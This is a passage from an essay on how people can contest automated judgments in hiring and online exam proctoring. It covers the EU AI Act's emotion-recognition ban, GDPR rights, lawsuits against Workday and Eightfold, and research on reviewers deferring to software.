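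A consent law would require an employer to tell a job applicant that software was going to analyze her face. She could then refuse and perhaps lose the interview, or sign and be marked down. Italy's data protection authority found students' consent to proctoring invalid for a similar reason. The notice still has some value, because a person who gets one knows there is something to ask about. Kristen Deyerler had to sue before she could find out what the software had done with her interview.

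A law that requires bias testing would probably not catch a problem affecting an applicant with facial paralysis. Most bias tests compare men with women and one race with another. New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools by sex, race and ethnicity since 2023, but not by disability. Even a very large employer may not have enough applicants with facial paralysis for a meaningful comparison. Bias tests also don't measure whether the software works. Still, testing is the only one of these methods that would find a problem applicants couldn't see, such as one with speaking speed in a transcript model.

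The EU ban would protect a job applicant if the software inferred an emotion from her face. She wouldn't have to show that she was treated worse than anyone else or that the software was inaccurate. If the software predicted her sales directly from her facial movements, she might have no protection until the high-risk rules start. She would struggle to find out which kind of software it was, so enforcing the ban depends heavily on inspectors who can demand to see the technical documents.

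### For and against a ban

The best argument for the ban is that it gives up very little of value. Faces are a weak guide to feelings, and HireVue itself said that nonverbal data added almost nothing to its predictions for most jobs. The preamble to the AI Act cites the technology's limited reliability, its lack of specificity and the way expressions vary between cultures and even within one person. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, states that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data.

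A ban also suits cases where the people affected can't refuse and can't see their scores. With a ban, regulators don't have to establish the accuracy of each product, a slow and expensive process they would have to repeat after every update.

One objection to the ban is that the evidence could change. Later studies with tens of thousands of videos found more regularity in expressions than the older research did, and a future system that combined face, voice and context might be considerably better but would still be banned. The ban could also discourage useful research, for example on detecting early signs of burnout, which the Commission's reading of the medical exception rules out at work. But even an accurate reading of an applicant's nervousness would be a poor guide to how well she would do the job. Accuracy could add to the harm, since an employer that knew about an employee's depression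 could misuse the information.

Another objection is that the ban is inconsistent, because human interviewers also read faces all the time, usually without training. It doesn't apply to a recruiter who watches the video and decides that someone seems cold. The objection is fair, but a vendor's model repeats any mistake with far more applicants than one recruiter can.

The strongest objection to the ban is that it doesn't cover text-based scoring. HireVue, the market leader, had moved to transcripts before the ban existed, so the ban prohibits something the company had already stopped selling. Software may still infer from an applicant's words that she lacks enthusiasm. But people express enthusiasm differently in different cultures, and a second-language speaker may seem unenthusiastic in a transcript because she knows fewer words for excitement.

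An interview is supposed to assess what people say, and a recruiter can read the transcript and dispute the score, whereas nobody can verify a feeling from a facial expression. That is a good reason to leave text analysis out of a ban, but it still needs rules. The EU classes its use in hiring as high-risk, which requires documentation, bias checks and trained overseers. These requirements don't apply until December 2027, so until then an applicant in the EU whose transcript gets a low score will have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law.

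## What a person needs to challenge an automated judgment

Data protection and equality law help only people who know they have something to contest. Someone who gets a low interview score or whose exam session is flagged has to find out that software judged her, see what it recorded, and learn how that led to the result. She then needs a reviewer who can change the result and a burden of proof she can meet without the vendor's data. The correction also has to come while the job is still open or the grade still matters.

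### A rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a call-center job through HireVue in 2026. She says "I led the team", and the software transcribes it as "I left the team". HireVue asks applicants to consent to AI scoring beforehand, so she knows about it, but she may never learn whether the score was the reason she was rejected. Some employers reject applicants automatically based on their scores and others watch the recordings, and the rejection email may be the same either way.

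HireVue recommends in its 2025 explainability statement that employers give applicants a feedback report describing how they did on each competency, but employers can switch the report off. The statement doesn't mention giving applicants the transcript, so an applicant who sees a poor result for teamwork might blame her nerves and never discover an error in the transcript.

If she suspects a mistake, HireVue directs her to the employer, which it says makes the decision. The recruiter can watch the recording and overrule the score. If the recruiter reports a concern to HireVue, its experts review the interview and rescore it if necessary. HireVue keeps the data needed for rescoring, and its policy is not to alter a score without first speaking to the customer. That is a reasonable safeguard against a vendor quietly changing results, but it makes the applicant depend on an employer that may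 already have plenty of good candidates and no reason to reopen the file.

She could have opted out of AI scoring, but she had to choose before she knew how badly the software would transcribe her.

HireVue recommends that employers keep the data for two years. At an employer that hires as fast as Hilton, which reported an average of five days, evidence of a mistake would still exist nearly two years after the job was filled.

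### A flagged student

A student flagged for looking away from the screen is better placed to challenge the judgment than a job applicant, because a university that wants to punish her has to tell her. At an American public university, she can also rely on the Constitution. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about high school suspensions, the Supreme Court required schools to tell students the charge, explain the evidence if they deny it, and hear their side. Private universities are bound mainly by their own rules, though most have some kind of hearing.

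She can usually get the recording. FERPA, the US law on student records, lets students inspect their education records, which should include a video the vendor holds for the university. But the university can take up to 45 days to comply, and the hearing may be over by then. She is less likely to see the settings that determined her suspicion level, or the data on classmates the software compared her with. The university has good privacy reasons to withhold the classmates' data.

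The video shows the student's eyes leaving the screen but not what she looked at, so it can't establish whether she cheated. Her main difficulty is that if the instructor treats the suspicion level as evidence, she has to prove that she was only thinking. Scratch paper, a disability record or a convincing account of how she solved the problem might help. The instructor who accused her may also judge her explanation, at least until she reaches an appeal panel.

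Delay can hurt the student even if she wins, because an open misconduct case may hold up a grade, a scholarship or a graduation. Still, her main problem is persuading someone, whereas the applicant probably never got the chance to argue. A student would be no better off than the applicant if her instructor saw a red flag, said nothing and marked her work more harshly.

### European rights to a human decision

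Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

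EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer could try to avoid the restriction by having a recruiter glance at the ranking, and a vendor could argue that it only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would be left unprotected, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wasn't responsible for the decision.

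HireVue's position resembles SCHUFA's, but SCHUFA scored people on its own account, while HireVue says it processes data on the employer's instructions. The ruling would therefore probably help an applicant more against the employer than against HireVue. The employer could argue that she consented, and that argument is stronger here than it was for Bocconi's exams because HireVue offers a human alternative. Even if her consent is valid, she could insist that a person review her interview.

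In February 2025 the court went further, ruling that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how their data led to an automated result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The case concerned a person in Austria who was refused a cheap phone contract after an automated credit check. One acceptable method might be to explain how different data would have changed the outcome. HireVue's technique of deleting phrases from an answer and rescoring it could produce something like this for an applicant, although the company describes it as a way to explain its models.

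Students can cite a 2017 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice decided that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. Recordings and flags should qualify as well. Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to apply to exams, because an instructor who watches the video before deciding is not relying solely on software. An instructor who fails every student flagged red, without opening a recording, is much closer to the SCHUFA case.

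Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a decision is not based "solely" on automated processing. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could show our applicant whether and how her score contributed to her rejection, but Article 86 gives her no right to a new decision. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules for hiring and exam software until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can use it sooner.

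### Vendors as the employer's agents

US law has no general equivalent of these rights, so applicants have tried to extend older laws to cover software vendors. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, even though federal discrimination law is aimed at employers and Workday hadn't considered hiring him.

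Judge Rita Lin first rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency. In her July *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she let the case continue because the law's definition of an employer includes its agents. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage".

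*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) uses the judge's comparison to explain a limit of the theory. An employer that sorts a spreadsheet by birthdate and removes everyone over 40 has discriminated, but the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent. Workday could be liable for what its AI does, but not for criteria the employer chose. By the same reasoning, HireVue would probably be liable for how its model rates an answer, and the employer for a cutoff that rejects the bottom third.

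Another objection is that, in agency law, an agent normally acts under the principal's control, but an employer has little control over how a vendor's model ranks people. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the ordinary legal meaning of "agent" allows for this limited control, and that the answer is already in Lin's reasoning.

The court has not rejected the theory so far. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to people outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screened out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their work history. Workday denies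 the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

Strydom reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday isn't free to open the accounts that hold it. The people suing Workday also can't get its bias tests of one screening tool, because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. The plaintiffs have had to look elsewhere for the statistics that a discrimination case usually depends on.

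On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed class action and break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them, and that the data the plaintiffs' expert received contained no ages. Workday also said that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

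That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail everywhere. Applicants to both groups of employers would report rejections even if the software made rejections more common. The argument about who was scored is more serious. Applicants can't prove that a feature ranked them without records of whether it was on, and Workday and its customers hold those records. The Dutch human rights body eased a similar problem for Robin Pocornie by making her university produce its records after she raised a credible suspicion. Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

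### Scores as consumer reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 on a legal theory that doesn't require them to show discrimination. Eightfold's software rates applicants for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. Fortune (2026) described the theory as the same idea that makes credit agencies explain a lower score. Kistler complained that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues" (reprinted in the National Law Review).

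The 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports used for hiring as well as for loans. Before rejecting an applicant because of such a report, an employer must give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. Fisher Phillips (2026), an employment law firm, notes that the employer must then wait a reasonable time before acting on the report and sending a final notice. If the applicant disputes something in the report, the agency that compiled it generally has 30 days to investigate.

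The Fair Credit Reporting Act would give an applicant more of what she needs than any other American law discussed here. She would learn of the report, see it and have a chance to correct it before losing the job. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik say they got none of this from Eightfold. The Act also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, which adds up across thousands of applicants.

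Eightfold argues that it makes software employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide, and that it isn't a credit bureau, according to a summary of its motion to dismiss in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs say that it compiles data about people. They allege that it labeled applicants "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The dispute is largely about where the data came from and who assembled it.

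The federal consumer finance bureau gave the theory some support in 2024 with guidance that favored treating such scores as consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. Eightfold filed its last known brief on the motion in July 2026, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). No ruling had been widely reported by early December.

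Even if Kistler wins, HireVue's applicants might not benefit. HireVue scores an interview the applicant gave for that particular job, which looks less like a dossier. A dispute process also works much better for correcting facts than opinions. An applicant could show that a report gave the wrong dates for her last job, and perhaps that a transcript had "left" where she said "led". She would have a harder time disputing a rating of "developing" for adaptability.

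Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given applicants a statement of reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. The state has since repealed it. Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports that the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, has narrower notice and disclosure duties.

### Whether reviewers disagree with the software

Almost all of these rights lead to a person reviewing the judgment, so their value depends on whether that person is willing to disagree with the software. Duolingo's proctors at first accepted half of the fake alerts planted in their work, and experiments elsewhere have found similar deference.

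Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the size of the effect could differ at a real company.

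Experience makes people less likely to follow a wrong automated judgment, but many experienced people still do. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The radiologists were specialists doing work they had trained for, and few instructors who review webcam footage have comparable training for that task.

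Better software can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they saw. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI because they spent less time and accepted its choices more readily. A vendor's high accuracy figure could therefore weaken the human check meant to catch the remaining errors.

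People do sometimes catch software errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined a child welfare hotline where a fault made the risk software display wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the people in the laboratory studies, they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. A recruiter can make a similar comparison by watching the interview, but not if all they see is a yellow label.

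Overruling the software can also be a mistake. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who hired against the test's recommendations more often than their peers made worse hires on average. A general right to have a manager reconsider might therefore make hiring less accurate and let favoritism back in. This is a good argument against letting managers follow their instincts, but a weak one against letting an applicant point out an error in the transcript. Reviewers are probably most useful when they have a specific error to check and evidence the software didn't have.

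### What review costs

If 1,000 people each record a 20-minute interview, watching them all would take 333 hours, which is the work employers bought the software to avoid. If the employer rejects 900 people and one in 20 of them asks for a review, watching only those 45 interviews would take 15 hours. The employer could reduce the number of requests by showing people their transcripts first, since most of them would find nothing wrong.

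Universities have so far saved money mainly by leaving flagged recordings unwatched. Schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11 percent of the sessions ProctorU's software flagged. A university can be fair without watching every flagged recording, which may be unrealistic, but it needs to watch the ones it intends to act on, as California's bar examiners did before they sent out notices.

Review also lets some cheats go. In the earlier example, software flagged 16 cheats and 98 honest people out of 1,000. Suppose careful reviewers clear 90 percent of the honest people and mistakenly clear a quarter of the cheats. They would clear about 88 honest people and four cheats, leaving 10 honest people and 12 cheats under suspicion. That seems an excellent result for a midterm, but on an exam that licenses doctors, four unqualified people could do a lot of harm. The examiners could ask anyone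 they still doubted to retake the test in a supervised room. This would take an honest person a day, but she wouldn't have to prove what she was looking at.

Vendors may also worry that disclosure helps people beat the system. That is a strong reason to keep future exam questions secret, but only a modest reason to hide thresholds. ProctorU has already published some of its thresholds, and the six students who cheated at Twente defeated Proctorio without needing to know any. Showing an accused student her own recording after the exam reveals very little that would help anyone cheat. In hiring, HireVue has published its full rating scale for communication, apparently without worrying that applicants would use it to game the assessment.

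The timing of a review matters as much as its quality, and it is easy to change. A university can leave a grade or scholarship in place until someone has watched the recording and heard the student's account. An employer could wait a few days before rejecting anyone, so that applicants can read their transcripts and report mistakes while the job is still open.
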